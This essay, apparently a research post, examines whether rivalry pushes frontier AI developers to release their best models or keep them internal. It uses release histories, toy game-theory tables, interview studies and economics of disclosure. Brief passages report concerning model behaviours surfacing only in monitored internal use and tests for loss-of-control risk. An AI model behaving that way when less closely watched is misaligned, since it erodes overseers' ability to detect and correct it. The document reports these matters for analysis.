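# Does competition force AI companies to show their most capable models?

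## What it means for an AI capability to be public

A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models at a given time. Once it has a working model, it can use the model in its own work, give a few chosen customers access, sell access to the public, or leave it unused.

A familiar argument is that competition limits AI companies' freedom to withhold their best models. Several companies sell close substitutes, and customers, investors and researchers can move to whichever has the best model, so a company that withholds its best work loses ground. If this is right, AI capabilities come into public view fairly soon after companies discover them. A company far ahead of its competitors would not face this pressure and could keep its strongest system to itself. Testing the argument requires a definition of "public view", because several groups get access to a model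 before the public does, and each learns something different about it.

In late 2026 the main American frontier developers are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta, and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI (Grok). Early in the year, the first four let outsiders examine their most capable internal models for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, publishes its models' weights, the files of numbers that make up a model, so anyone can download and run them. Safe Superintelligence, an American start-up, is unusual in that it has announced "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) infer from this in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that it will very likely release nothing it builds along the way.

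### From training to release

Claude Mythos Preview is a convenient example because Anthropic published several of the dates. Most of what follows comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. A system card is a developer's report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards.

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. After pretraining, the training team knows quite precisely how well the model predicts text, but still mostly has to guess what the model will be able to do for a user.

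Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and behaves roughly as its developer wants. Anthropic's staff tested "snapshots" of Mythos Preview taken at various points. They also had a "helpful only" version without any safeguards, which is useful because testers learn little about whether a model could help with a weapon if it refuses to. Early signs in training suggested very strong general capabilities. Because the model might damage the company's own systems, Anthropic for the first time held a 24-hour review of its alignment (whether it acts as its developer intends) before letting staff use it widely.

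Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, after the model passed a 24-hour review. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. At this stage, employees beyond those who train and test the model begin to work with it, and they learn things that the tests missed. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that Anthropic acknowledged that the most concerning behaviours emerged only in monitored internal use, after the review. So even the developer does not fully know on the first day what the model can do. Outsiders know even less, and Anthropic gave the date when internal use began in the system card, 42 days later.

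Some outsiders get access earlier, as testers. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos to several external groups, including government organisations, to test it for risks such as cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and loss of human control. METR had an early version for a limited time in March. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR estimated the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. An interval that wide suggests that even a capable tester can learn only a limited amount in a short visit. Testers' agreements with the developer determine what they may share publicly.

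On 7 April Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to organisations that maintain important software infrastructure, and only for cybersecurity work. These partners can learn how well the model finds flaws in their own code, but not much about how well it would do scientific research. Everyone else got only the system card, which is more than 240 pages long. Anthropic restricted access mainly because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. It said that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rulebook, had not required the decision.

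A different model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, illustrates the step to public release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described the model's hacking abilities on 1 September, when outside customers could not yet use it. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI released it two days later to customers in Daybreak, its programme for giving cyber defenders wider access, with ordinary paying subscribers to follow. After a public release, anyone who pays can run their own tests and may happen to find failures that no tester thought to look for. Rivals can do the same, and can also try distillation, training their own model on the released model's outputs.

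Even when a company releases a model, the public may not get all of its capabilities. OpenAI at first reserved Astra's most advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers. It also noted that its published hacking scores came from a version with Daybreak access, not the one ordinary users would get.

### Using, hearing about, checking

"Public" can mean that outsiders can use a model, that its developer has told them what it can do, or that they can check what the developer told them. People switch between these meanings without noticing, but a capability can easily be public in one sense and not in another.

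A company can reveal a capability without releasing the model that has it. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI was widely known to have a model that performed at gold-medal level on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) pointed out that the model was still months away from release.

People also often have access to a capability without knowing about it. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) argued that the year's largest advances were in coding agents, programs that write and run software on their own, which most people never use. Someone who asks a chatbot what film to watch will not notice that it has become much better at software engineering. Still, a programmer with a subscription could have found out in an afternoon, so it seems right to call such a capability public.

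When a company keeps a model internal, checking its capabilities is the hardest thing for outsiders to do. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that covered, among other things, how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR then compared the public report with a private version and much other internal data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that they also concluded the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". A careful reader of the public report could not have worked that out,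 and a Claude subscription would not have helped much, because some of the relevant evidence concerned models that nobody outside the company could use.

But METR's check did not let anyone else check the facts. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. That may well be a good reason, but it means that the rest of the world now hears about the matter from two organisations instead of one, which is a limited improvement.

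Public release allows a fair amount of outside checking. If a company reports a benchmark score for a model that anyone can buy access to, a sceptic can rerun the benchmark within days. The argument from competition is mainly about use, because customers pay to use models, but much of its interest comes from the checking that use allows.

### Two ways to measure how far behind the public is

The time gap is the time between a model becoming usable inside the company and its public release. It was about six months for OpenAI's GPT-4, according to Stix and colleagues. Anyone can calculate a model's time gap if the company gives both dates. The capability gap is how much better the best internal model is than the best publicly released one on a given date. Measuring it requires scores for the internal model, which outsiders cannot run. Both models' scores must also be on a common scale, such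 as a capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

When AI progress speeds up or slows down, the capability gap between a company's best internal model and its best public one changes, even if the release delay stays the same. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's best internal model improves by 1 point a month on some index, and that the company releases every model three months after its staff can first use it. The public then always has the company's best model from three months earlier, so the gap is 3 points. If progress doubles to 2 points a month and the delay stays at three months, the gap grows to 6 points over the next three months.

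| Month | Best internal model | Best public model | Time gap | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 97 | 3 months | 3 points |
| 1 | 102 | 98 | 3 months | 4 points |
| 2 | 104 | 99 | 3 months | 5 points |
| 3 | 106 | 100 | 3 months | 6 points |
| 4 | 108 | 102 | 3 months | 6 points |

The capability gap has doubled, although each model still waits three months before release. At a steady pace, the capability gap is the pace multiplied by the time gap, so it has grown from 3 points (1 × 3) to 6 (2 × 3). To get back to 3 points, the company would have to release its models after a month and a half. The public column still climbs by one point a month up to month 3, so people who watch only released models see no acceleration until month 4, three months after it appears inside the company.

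Real models arrive in jumps, so the capability gap is widest just before a release and shrinks just after. The doubling is at least plausible. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Time gaps also have a weakness, because nobody can finish measuring one until the developer releases the model. An average over released models therefore leaves out the models that developers never release, and those matter most for judging whether companies hold things back.

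### The claim in its strong and weak forms, and its converse

The strong form of the claim is that close competition is enough to make a developer release its best model, whatever it would otherwise prefer. One clear case would disprove this if a company with close competitors used a better model internally and kept it from the public for much longer than testing requires.

"At its heels" and "much longer" are vague, so a defender of the strong form can answer any counterexample by saying that the rivals were not that close or that the safety work was not finished. It helps to define the terms beforehand. A rival might count as close if it could match the company's best released model within a few months, and a model as plainly withheld if the company still has not released it when a rival releases an equally capable one. That standard is demanding, and a model that fails to meet it could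 still count somewhat against the strong form. Restricted releases are also hard to classify. In April, Mythos Preview was available to some customers but not to the general public, and the strong form, as stated, is about the general public.

The weak form is only that rivalry shortens the gap between developing a model and releasing it. One withheld model does not refute this, but a pattern of gaps that are no shorter in a tight field than when one company has a comfortable lead would count against it. The claim also needs to specify whether the gap is measured in time or in capability. If the company in the table came under pressure and cut its time gap from three months to two, just as its rate of progress doubled, its capability gap would settle at 4 points, up from 3. The public would then be further behind in capability than before, even though rivalry had sped up every release.

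Competition may also give companies reasons to withhold their most capable models. Stix and colleagues argue that once models can do the work of AI researchers, a company may gain more by using them internally than by selling access to them, and may want to keep them from competitors. Delaney and Acharya make much the same point about tools that speed up research. If they are right, the gap between internal and public models should widen as competition intensifies, which is the opposite of what the weak form predicts. Both sides may be right about different products, with competition pushing companies to release chatbots but keep automated researchers internal.

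The converse is that a dominant leader, meaning a developer so far ahead that no rival could soon match its best released model, would withhold its best models. This does not follow from the strong form, because rivalry might be enough to force release without being the only cause. A company without close rivals might still release its best models to earn revenue. A dominant leader that kept promptly releasing its best models would be evidence against the converse, at least if it did so for long enough to rule out a whim.

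Such evidence is hard to gather, partly because a field with this many strong companies seldom has a dominant leader. Outsiders also rank developers mostly by the models they can try, so a company that pulled far ahead and didn't reveal it would look to them like one of several close competitors. Observers are therefore most likely to miss the cases that best fit the converse.

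## The argument that rivals force release, step by step

The argument has four steps:

1. A company that releases a better model earns revenue that it would not otherwise get.
2. When a rival releases a better model, some of that revenue goes to the rival instead.
3. Holding back its best model therefore costs a company more when its rivals are close.
4. A company without close rivals avoids this cost, so it can keep its best model to itself.

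Economists made parts of this argument early on. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, warned that competition might lead AI companies to deploy products faster and invest less in safety research. But they did not expect much competition among the most capable models. These models cost a great deal to train and little to run, so the cost per user falls as a company gains users. They thought this would push the market towards a natural monopoly, or at most a handful of producers. That was reasonable in 2023, when OpenAI had a clear lead. But Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* says five, six or seven developers may now share the frontier.

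The clearest statement of the fourth step is in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). In it, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson asked whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. They argued that competition gives companies a very strong incentive to sell "better products sooner to more people for less money". A merged project, they said, would have no competitors to keep up with, so it would lack this incentive and could more easily keep the most advanced systems to itself. A government could require the project to sell access, for example by letting many companies adapt and resell its models, but Hadshar and Davidson answered that this would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to reverse.

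Davidson and Hadshar also posted the note on the forum LessWrong, where one reader argued that a project with a big lead would have a strong reason to sell its models, because it could charge far more than they cost to run. The reply was that the project could sell weaker models at a large markup and keep the most advanced ones to extend its lead. The reader mostly accepted this, but objected that a stronger reason to keep the latest system for research would outweigh the reason to sell it without eliminating that reason. The fourth step should therefore say only that a company without rivals has one fewer reason to release.

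The reader also wondered whether five equally advanced projects might all decline to sell. Suppose it costs $10 million to set up a service, and a lone seller makes $100 million, but several sellers drive the price down to running costs and each loses its $10 million. Each project would most like to be the only seller, but would rather nobody sold than everybody did. The reply was that any one of them could start selling anyway, and that projects cannot rely on investment forever. The reader also thought the outcome unlikely, because a basic service may be cheap to set up and the first seller may keep its customers even after others catch up, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. The worry is weaker still for today's developers, who have already built their services, so if they all hold back, it will be because selling has drawbacks other than the setup cost.

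### Whether customers really leave

There is decent evidence that business customers want to be able to switch. Several enterprise leaders told Axios that their IT teams avoid long commitments to one model so they can change providers as the lead changes hands (*AI's endless game of thrones*, 2026). In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, described a "very rapid treadmill of constant leapfrogging" between developers. Usage data appear broadly consistent with this. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found frequent turnover among the leading models.

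But turnover could come from customers moving between one company's models, or from new customers arriving. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, tried to distinguish these. He collected daily usage figures from 11 January to 11 April 2025 from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers access hundreds of models. He looked at how usage of competing models changed when a new one came out.

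Customers adopted new models quickly, and usage settled within a few weeks, but these customers mostly did not come from rivals. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usage of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, visibly fell, while usage of models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Meta showed no obvious change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash soon had more usage than any of the models Fradkin compared it with, and usage of those models did not drop as it grew. Fradkin concluded that Gemini 2.0 Flash had brought new demand to the market. Usage of Gemini 2.5 Pro also grew quickly without an obvious loss to other companies, although at first developers could use only a free version with tight limits.

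Claude 3.7 Sonnet's popularity fits the second step even less well. It remained more popular than Gemini 2.5 Pro despite costing more than twice as much ($3 per million tokens, or word fragments, against $1.25) and scoring lower on one coding benchmark (60.4% without its extended reasoning mode, against 72.9%). Apparently a company can fall behind on a benchmark and keep its customers for at least a few weeks. Fradkin suggests that the benchmarks may miss a difference in quality, or that coding tools may work better with the model they were developed with.

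It is unclear how widely these results apply. OpenRouter customers were spending only about $200,000 a day by April 2025, mostly through programming and role-playing apps, and the data leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT directly. Three launches in three months is also a very small sample, and other events in the same weeks may have affected the results. Whether customers stick to one supplier also depends on who is counted. Fradkin found that popular apps use several models at once, whereas Demirer and colleagues found that most firms concentrate on a single one. Both can be true, since many firms, each with its own preferred model, may use the same app.

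The second step holds only in a weaker form. A company that holds back while a rival releases may keep its existing customers, but it will miss many new ones, who are worth a lot in a market growing this fast. Still, losing growth is less frightening than losing existing business, and a company might accept slower growth for some time if it had a good reason.

### What a company gives away by releasing

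Rivals can learn from a released model through distillation, which means training their own models on its outputs. They can't do this if the company keeps the model internal. *Release tension*, a news article from April 2026, lists protection from copying as the first of three benefits to developers of releasing models in stages. Two months earlier, Anthropic had complained of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns by three Chinese developers. Fast Company Middle East reports that someone allegedly sent Google's Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to try to find out what makes it work so well.

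A company loses more to distillation the further its released model is ahead of its rivals' models. Rivals may save months of work by copying a model well ahead of their own, but they learn little from copying one that is only as good as what they already have. The first company to release a new capability therefore probably loses more than the second, which makes releasing second easier than releasing first.

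Releasing a model also uses some of a company's limited supply of chips, leaving fewer for research experiments. A company that keeps its best model internal still has to serve its older ones, so release only takes up the extra computing power that the new model's customers need, which may be a lot if the model is popular. A chip shortage also reduces the benefit of release, because a company without spare chips can't serve the customers it would win. Fradkin notes that limits of this kind may stop any one provider from capturing the market.

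Rivals can also use the model in their own work. If it helps its developer write code and run experiments, it will do much the same for a competitor with a subscription. A company could refuse to sell to competitors, and something like this is already happening. In *The great segmentation*, the investor Tomasz Tunguz gives several cases of a market splitting into closed camps. After SpaceX, which also owns a frontier developer, bought the coding company Cursor, OpenAI moved to cut off Cursor's access to its models from 12 November 2026. OpenAI also cited earlier breaches of contract, so competition may not have been its only reason. Even a company that refuses to sell to rivals will find it hard to keep them all out when millions of people have accounts.

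### Too valuable to sell

All these drawbacks grow as models improve, which leads some people to expect that companies will eventually stop selling their best ones. Stix and colleagues, for instance, were thinking of companies using those models for AI research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that Claude already plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude", and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has set a goal of a "true automated AI researcher by March of 2028". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds other uses, such as giving an internal model access to detailed user data or having it work on business strategy with confidential information. Some of these uses are too sensitive to offer to outsiders, and where a small lead in capability decides who wins, a company has strong incentives to reserve its most capable system for them.

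Big Technology applies the idea to products, and its reasoning depends on how far ahead a company is. If one or two companies have a long lead, they should sell their best models at a high markup. If several companies are level, competition drives down the price of models, so companies make their money from products built on them. A company with a narrow lead, as OpenAI and Anthropic are said to have, may do best to keep its strongest model to itself and use it to build products that competitors cannot build with older models.

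This almost reverses the argument from competition, since the company with a long lead sells access to its model and the one with close rivals holds back. I think the disagreement arises because rivals affect both sides of the decision. They lower the price a company can charge for access, which gives it a reason to find another use for the model. But they also shorten the time the model stays ahead, and three months is not long to build a product for accountants, for example, and persuade them to buy it. A dominant leader would have much more time, so a longer lead does not remove the temptation to keep the model.

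The usual example of a developer moving into products is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* describes how it came to compete directly with Cursor, one of Anthropic's best customers. Claude Code, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot now hold over 70% of the market for AI coding tools, in roughly equal shares. But Anthropic won its share while also selling models to Cursor. This case is good evidence that developers will compete with their customers, which Vipra and Korinek worried about in 2023, but much weaker evidence that they will stop selling models to them.

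The main reply is that companies have to pay for training. Dean Ball, a policy writer, argues in *35 thoughts on what has happened and what America should do* that companies recoup a significant fraction of a frontier model's enormous cost in the few months after its release. After that, competitors catch up and margins shrink, so every week of delay shortens the most profitable period. Ball was objecting to government limits on who may use frontier models, but a company that delays a release by choice loses the same weeks. He adds that the companies building $100 billion data centres expect to sell to more or less the whole world. Falling prices are consistent with his point about margins. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report in a later version of the *Emerging Market* paper that the price of a given level of intelligence has fallen roughly a thousandfold.

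The money already spent on a model matters because the company must pay for the next model too. In itself, that spending should not affect whether to release the model, since the money is gone either way. The reply works best for companies with close rivals. If such a company waits six months, its model will be ordinary when it comes out, and it will never recover the lost sales. A dominant leader also has to earn its money back eventually, but it can wait six months and still sell the same model at much the same price.

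Big Technology raises similar objections to its own prediction. Keeping the best models off the market would probably destroy the revenue from selling access to them, a real concern for companies about to go public. Altman has also disavowed the idea, saying of the technology that he wants to "put that in everyone's hands". He may well mean it, but he would have reason to say so even if he didn't.

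### A worked example

The following example combines these considerations, using invented figures in millions of dollars a month. A company is selling an old model and has just finished a better one. It releases the new model if the extra sales exceed the cost of releasing it. That cost includes the help to rivals, the extra chips, and the lost advantage of being the only one to use the model.

Suppose first that the company has no rivals. Its old model has sales of 80, and the new one would replace it with sales of 90, mostly to the same customers, much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet took over from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Releasing the new model would add only 10 in sales, so if the release costs 20, the company holds the model back.

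Now suppose a rival has released an equally good model. The company's old model would sell only 10 against it, and the new one would sell 50. Releasing the new model adds 40 in sales, which is more than the same cost of 20, so the company releases it. The company's model and its reasons to keep it back are the same as before, so the decision changed because of the rival's release.

We still need to explain why the rival released in the first place. Suppose two companies have each just finished such a model. If both hold it back, each sells 40 of its old one. If only one releases, it sells 75 and the other sells 10. Releasing therefore adds 35 to a company's sales if the other holds back, and 40 if the other releases. The following shows what each company has left after paying the cost of release.

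| Cost of releasing | Both release | Both hold | One releases alone | Its rival, holding | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 each | 40 each | 55 | 10 | Both release |
| 38 | 12 each | 40 each | 37 | 10 | Both release, or both hold |
| 60 | -10 each | 40 each | 15 | 10 | Both hold |

An outcome is stable if neither company could do better by changing its decision alone. At a cost of 20, each company does better by releasing, regardless of what the other does, so both release and get 30 each. They would have got 40 each if both had held. The argument from competition describes this prisoner's dilemma, in which the companies would like to hold back but cannot trust each other to do it.

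At a cost of 60, neither company releases, even if the other does. If its rival releases, a company gets 10 by holding and loses 10 by following. The competition is as fierce as before, but the rewards are too small to make either company give the model up.

At a cost of 38, the result depends on what each company expects the other to do. If both are holding back their models, a company that releases gets 37 instead of 40, so both keep holding back. If both have released, a company that withdraws its model gets 10 instead of 12, so both keep selling. The sales figures don't determine which of these will happen. But holding back is the more fragile arrangement, because either company can end it at any time by releasing, and a company that has released a model can't undo what rivals learned from it. In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted models with strong hacking abilities to selected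 users within a week of each other, which looks a little like both holding back, though they had other reasons too.

The example also shows when rivalry makes a difference. Below a cost of 10, even a company without rivals releases its model. Between 10 and 35, a lone company holds its model back, while two competitors release theirs. From 35 to 40, the outcome depends on expectations, and above 40 nobody releases. So whether competition forces release depends both on how close the rivals are and on how much the model is worth to a company while nobody else has it. If that value rose from 20 to 60 because models had become good at AI research, competition would stop forcing releases, even though no company had pulled ahead.

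The result depends on how loyal customers are. If the old model kept sales of 35 against a rival's better one, instead of 10, the company would gain only 15 by releasing its own better model. At a cost of 20, it would hold that model back. Fradkin's results suggest that this case may be closer to the truth over a few weeks, but it probably isn't over a year. Economists have more careful models of when competitors disclose what they have, but this simple one shows that the argument can fail even if customers care about quality and rivals are close.

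### Selling something less than the best model

In the argument so far, the company either releases its best model or holds it back. In practice, it can also sell a weaker version. Davidson and Hadshar suggested this for a monopolist, but a company under pressure from rivals can do it too.

Suppose the company in the example faces a rival that has released an equal model, and that releasing its own best model would cost 20. The company can instead train a smaller model on the best one's outputs and release that. The smaller model would bring in 40 in sales and cost 5 to release, because rivals could learn less from it and it needs fewer chips. The company would be left with 35 if it released the smaller model, 30 if it released the best one, and 10 if it released neither. So the rival forces the company to release a better model than its old one, but not its best.

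I think the most serious gap in the argument is that a company only has to match the best model its rivals have *released* to keep its customers. Their internal models matter only if they might release them soon. If every company holds back its strongest model and sells a weaker one, they can compete hard without releasing the strongest ones. A company that wants more customers can offer a slightly better version, and its rivals will have to respond, so the versions on sale will keep improving. But each company will stop when the next improvement would give away more than it earns.

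Some companies already restrict their strongest models more than their weaker ones. Tunguz reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5, its strongest model, only through a programme for trusted companies, but has sold its sibling Fable more widely. The Chinese developer Z.ai let anyone download a small model, GLM-5.3-Flash, in August 2026. Two days later, it made hosting its flagship model subject to a review that depends on the hosting company's revenue.

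A company can also give some users access to a model before others, and it can have good reasons besides profit. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) describes a game in which an AI laboratory decides how capable a model a defender and an attacker can each use, and when. If both get the same model at the same time, the defender is no safer, however good the model is, because the attacker improves as well. The defender benefits from having a better model than the attacker. When the game uses capability estimates for real releases, the laboratory's best choice is to give defenders the model early, and attacks become less frequent. Those estimates come from a panel of language models, so I would not put much weight on the exact results. The logic is plausible, but it assumes that the attacker cannot get an equally good model elsewhere. If a rival laboratory released one to everybody, the defender would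 lose its advantage and the first laboratory would lose most of its reason to wait.

### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. One question was whether, if AI systems could significantly accelerate AI research, organisations would deploy such models or keep them internal.

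Twenty of them gave a clear answer. Half expected companies to keep the models internal, and only 20% expected public deployment. The other six gave mixed answers. Three of these thought it would vary by company because, for instance, Meta had a more open culture than OpenAI.

Competition can be a reason to keep the most capable models internal as well as a reason to release them. The most common reason interviewees gave for expecting companies to keep the models, raised in 12 interviews, was that releasing them would speed up competitors. Limited computing power came up in 10 interviews. One former frontier-company researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries, in which case few customers could outbid the company's own research team. Six interviews mentioned security or the danger of capabilities spreading.

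On the other side, financial pressure came up in 10 interviews, including pressure from competitors who do release. One start-up founder said, "Holding a model back is expensive", and thought that researchers preoccupied with superintelligence forget that companies have to keep raising money and showing revenue growth. In 7 interviews, researchers expected governments to step in, which would reveal capabilities for reasons unrelated to competition. Business models and culture came up in 6 interviews, and in 3 the interviewees doubted that companies could keep such secrets for long.

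The value of outside expertise came up in four interviews. A researcher at a frontier company said that developers have "incredibly less domain expertise in every other field apart from AI", and so gain more by selling to people who know those fields than by trying to automate everything themselves. This is a good reply to the idea that companies will hoard their models to build products, but it applies poorly to AI research, the one field where they have all the expertise they need.

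Several participants also expected companies to compromise between releasing their most capable models and withholding them. One doctoral student predicted that companies would train a large model but not release it, because it would be uneconomical to run and easy for others to distil. Instead, the companies would distil it themselves and sell the resulting cheaper models.

The percentages should not be treated as a poll of the profession, because most of those invited did not take part. Ten of the participants came through personal recommendations and contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers, which may favour people who already worry about secret development. One author alone worked out the categories of reasons, and Anthropic's model Claude sorted the participants into those who expected internal use and those who expected release. The abstract also gives a higher figure,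 with 17 of the 25 expecting systems with advanced coding or research abilities to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments. That claim is somewhat different, but it is hard to reconcile with only half of 20. The interviews took place about five months before Anthropic started using Mythos Preview, so participants were guessing about a decision that companies had barely begun to face.

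## What economics and other industries show about rivalry and secrecy

Companies and researchers in other fields have been deciding what to reveal for much longer than AI developers have. Manufacturers decide how much to tell investors, and biologists decide when to publish. Economists have modeled both decisions and have fairly good data on them.

### A monopolist replaces its own sales

In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow explained why a monopolist gains less from a new product than a newcomer does. The monopolist's new product mostly replaces its own old sales, whereas all of the newcomer's earnings are a gain because it has no old sales to lose. Economists call this the "replacement effect", and it is why the lone company in the worked release decision had so little to gain.

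In Arrow's model, the monopolist faced no risk that someone else would get the invention first. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery added that risk in 1982. Suppose a monopolist earns 80 a month from its old product, and an outsider could patent a better one, after which the two would earn 35 a month each. The outsider would pay up to 35 a month for the patent, but the monopolist would pay up to 45, because losing the patent would cut its earnings from 80 to 35. It would pay this even if it never intended to sell the new product, in which case the patent would be what economists call a sleeping patent.

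A monopolist can rush to invent something and then have little reason to sell it soon. The same could be true of a leading AI company, so heavy spending on training does not show that the company plans to release the result. But unlike an unused patent, which stops others from selling the invention, an unreleased model doesn't stop anyone from training their own. An AI leader could protect its existing sales by withholding a model only until a rival caught up.

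### When silence looks like bad news

In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that sellers may reveal the quality of their products even when nothing requires them to. Suppose products score anywhere from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and customers pay according to the score they expect. If every company stays silent, customers expect 50, so any company with a higher score does better by proving it. Customers then realise that the companies still silent all score below 50, and expect 25 from them, so companies above 25 want to prove their scores too. This continues until every company except the worst has a reason to prove its score.

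Robert Verrecchia argued in 1983 that disclosure hurts a company if it helps rivals. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and revealing a score takes 20 points off its value to the company. A company scoring 30 would keep only 10 by disclosing, so it prefers to stay silent and have customers assume it matches the average silent company, which scores 20. Companies above 40 still disclose. If the loss rises to 60 points, none do.

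In Verrecchia's model, the cost of disclosure is the same for everyone. This is probably wrong for AI, since a stronger AI model gives rivals more to learn from. All the figures in this table are invented, and the last row shows what can happen if the cost is much higher for the best products.

| Cost of revealing a score | Who reveals | Score customers expect from a silent company |
|---|---|---|
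| 0 | Everyone but the very worst | 0 |
| 20 | Scores above 40 | 20 |
| 60 | Nobody | 50 |
| 20 for scores up to 80, 70 above that | Scores between about 66 and 80 | About 46 |

In the last row, the best and worst companies both stay silent, and customers can't tell them apart. A company that is good but not among the best has the strongest reason to show its capabilities.

In the theoretical model in *On Market Concentration and Disclosure* (Cheynel and Ziv, 2020), the cost of disclosing information that helps competitors rises with the number of competitors and with how easily customers can substitute one product for another. AI models are fairly close substitutes, so on this account an extra rival gives a company another reason to withhold information.

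These arguments are about information, which an AI company can give out without releasing a model, as OpenAI did with its mathematics result in 2025. So if customers read silence as bad news, the company has a reason to announce its model, but it has a reason to release the model only if they won't believe the announcement. Even then, an outside tester may be able to convince them more cheaply than a release would. And if nobody outside the company knows that a better model exists, nobody will think worse of the company for not mentioning it.

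### Publishing early for fear of being overtaken

Scientists usually want to reveal their work, but have to decide when. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) models researchers who have breakthroughs in private and decide how long to let them mature before publishing. Waiting longer produces better research, but somebody else may publish first.

Suppose a finding becomes 12% more valuable in the first month of further work, then 9%, 6% and 3% in the following months, and then stops improving. A researcher who is sure nobody else is working on it waits four months. If there is a 5% chance each month that a rival publishes first and takes all the credit, she publishes after three months, because the fourth month's 3% isn't worth the risk. At a 10% chance, she publishes after one month. Closer rivalry therefore leads her to publish earlier, when the work is less finished.

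There is good evidence that this happens. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied 20,434 protein structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive to which biologists worldwide contribute. The archive suits the question unusually well because it has objective measures of how well each team did its work, separate from how interesting the protein is. Hill and Stein used facts known before a project began, such as how many papers already discussed the protein, to predict how many citations its structure would receive. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with proteins at the 10th.

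Proteins near the top were 4 percentage points more likely to be the subject of a race between teams, a 60% increase. Scientists finished their structures more than two months faster, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. The timing result is less certain than the quality result because the archive doesn't record the months teams spent growing crystals before collecting data.

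Hill and Stein's results suggest that racing explains at least part of the drop in quality, though important proteins might also be harder to work on. Hill and Stein looked at a group of federally funded scientists whose job was to add a wide variety of structures to the archive and who cared much less about publishing first. As a protein's importance rose, quality fell less among these scientists than among others. In a survey experiment across several sciences, researchers also worked faster and did fewer quality checks when told that their project was very competitive.

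The penalty for losing a race to publish is smaller than scientists expect. A second study by Hill and Stein, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), identified 1,611 races in which two or more teams finished the same structure before any of them published. The losing papers received 21% fewer citations, or 44% of the total for the pair, but the 822 structural biologists surveyed expected 59% fewer. They also estimated the chance of being overtaken between submission and publication at 27%, when it was about 3%.

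AI developers may make the same mistake, because they can't see each other's internal models either. If they overestimate how close their rivals are, they will release sooner than competition requires. A company that wrongly thinks it is well ahead will feel free to wait. So the pressure to release comes from what a company believes about its rivals, and it could be strong even if they are months behind.

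Competition did not make structural biologists open in general. In the same study's survey, 80% of respondents said they rarely or never circulated findings before a journal published them. Scientists raced to publish their claims, which earned them credit, but even after publishing they did not always want to share the data, which would help their competitors. Hill and Stein report in the online appendix that scientists prefer to delay releasing a structure for as long as they can, to keep their advantage in follow-up work. It took a rule to make them share the data. In 1998, leading journals and the US National Institutes of Health began to require scientists to deposit their structures before publication.

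Competition seems to have similarly mixed effects in astronomy. *Insights into the effects of indicators on knowledge production in Astronomy* (2018), which draws on interviews, links competition and pressure to publish both to premature publication and to researchers withholding information. This suggests that competition may lead AI companies to announce capabilities earlier, and perhaps to release products based on them earlier, but also to be more secretive about anything a competitor could build on.

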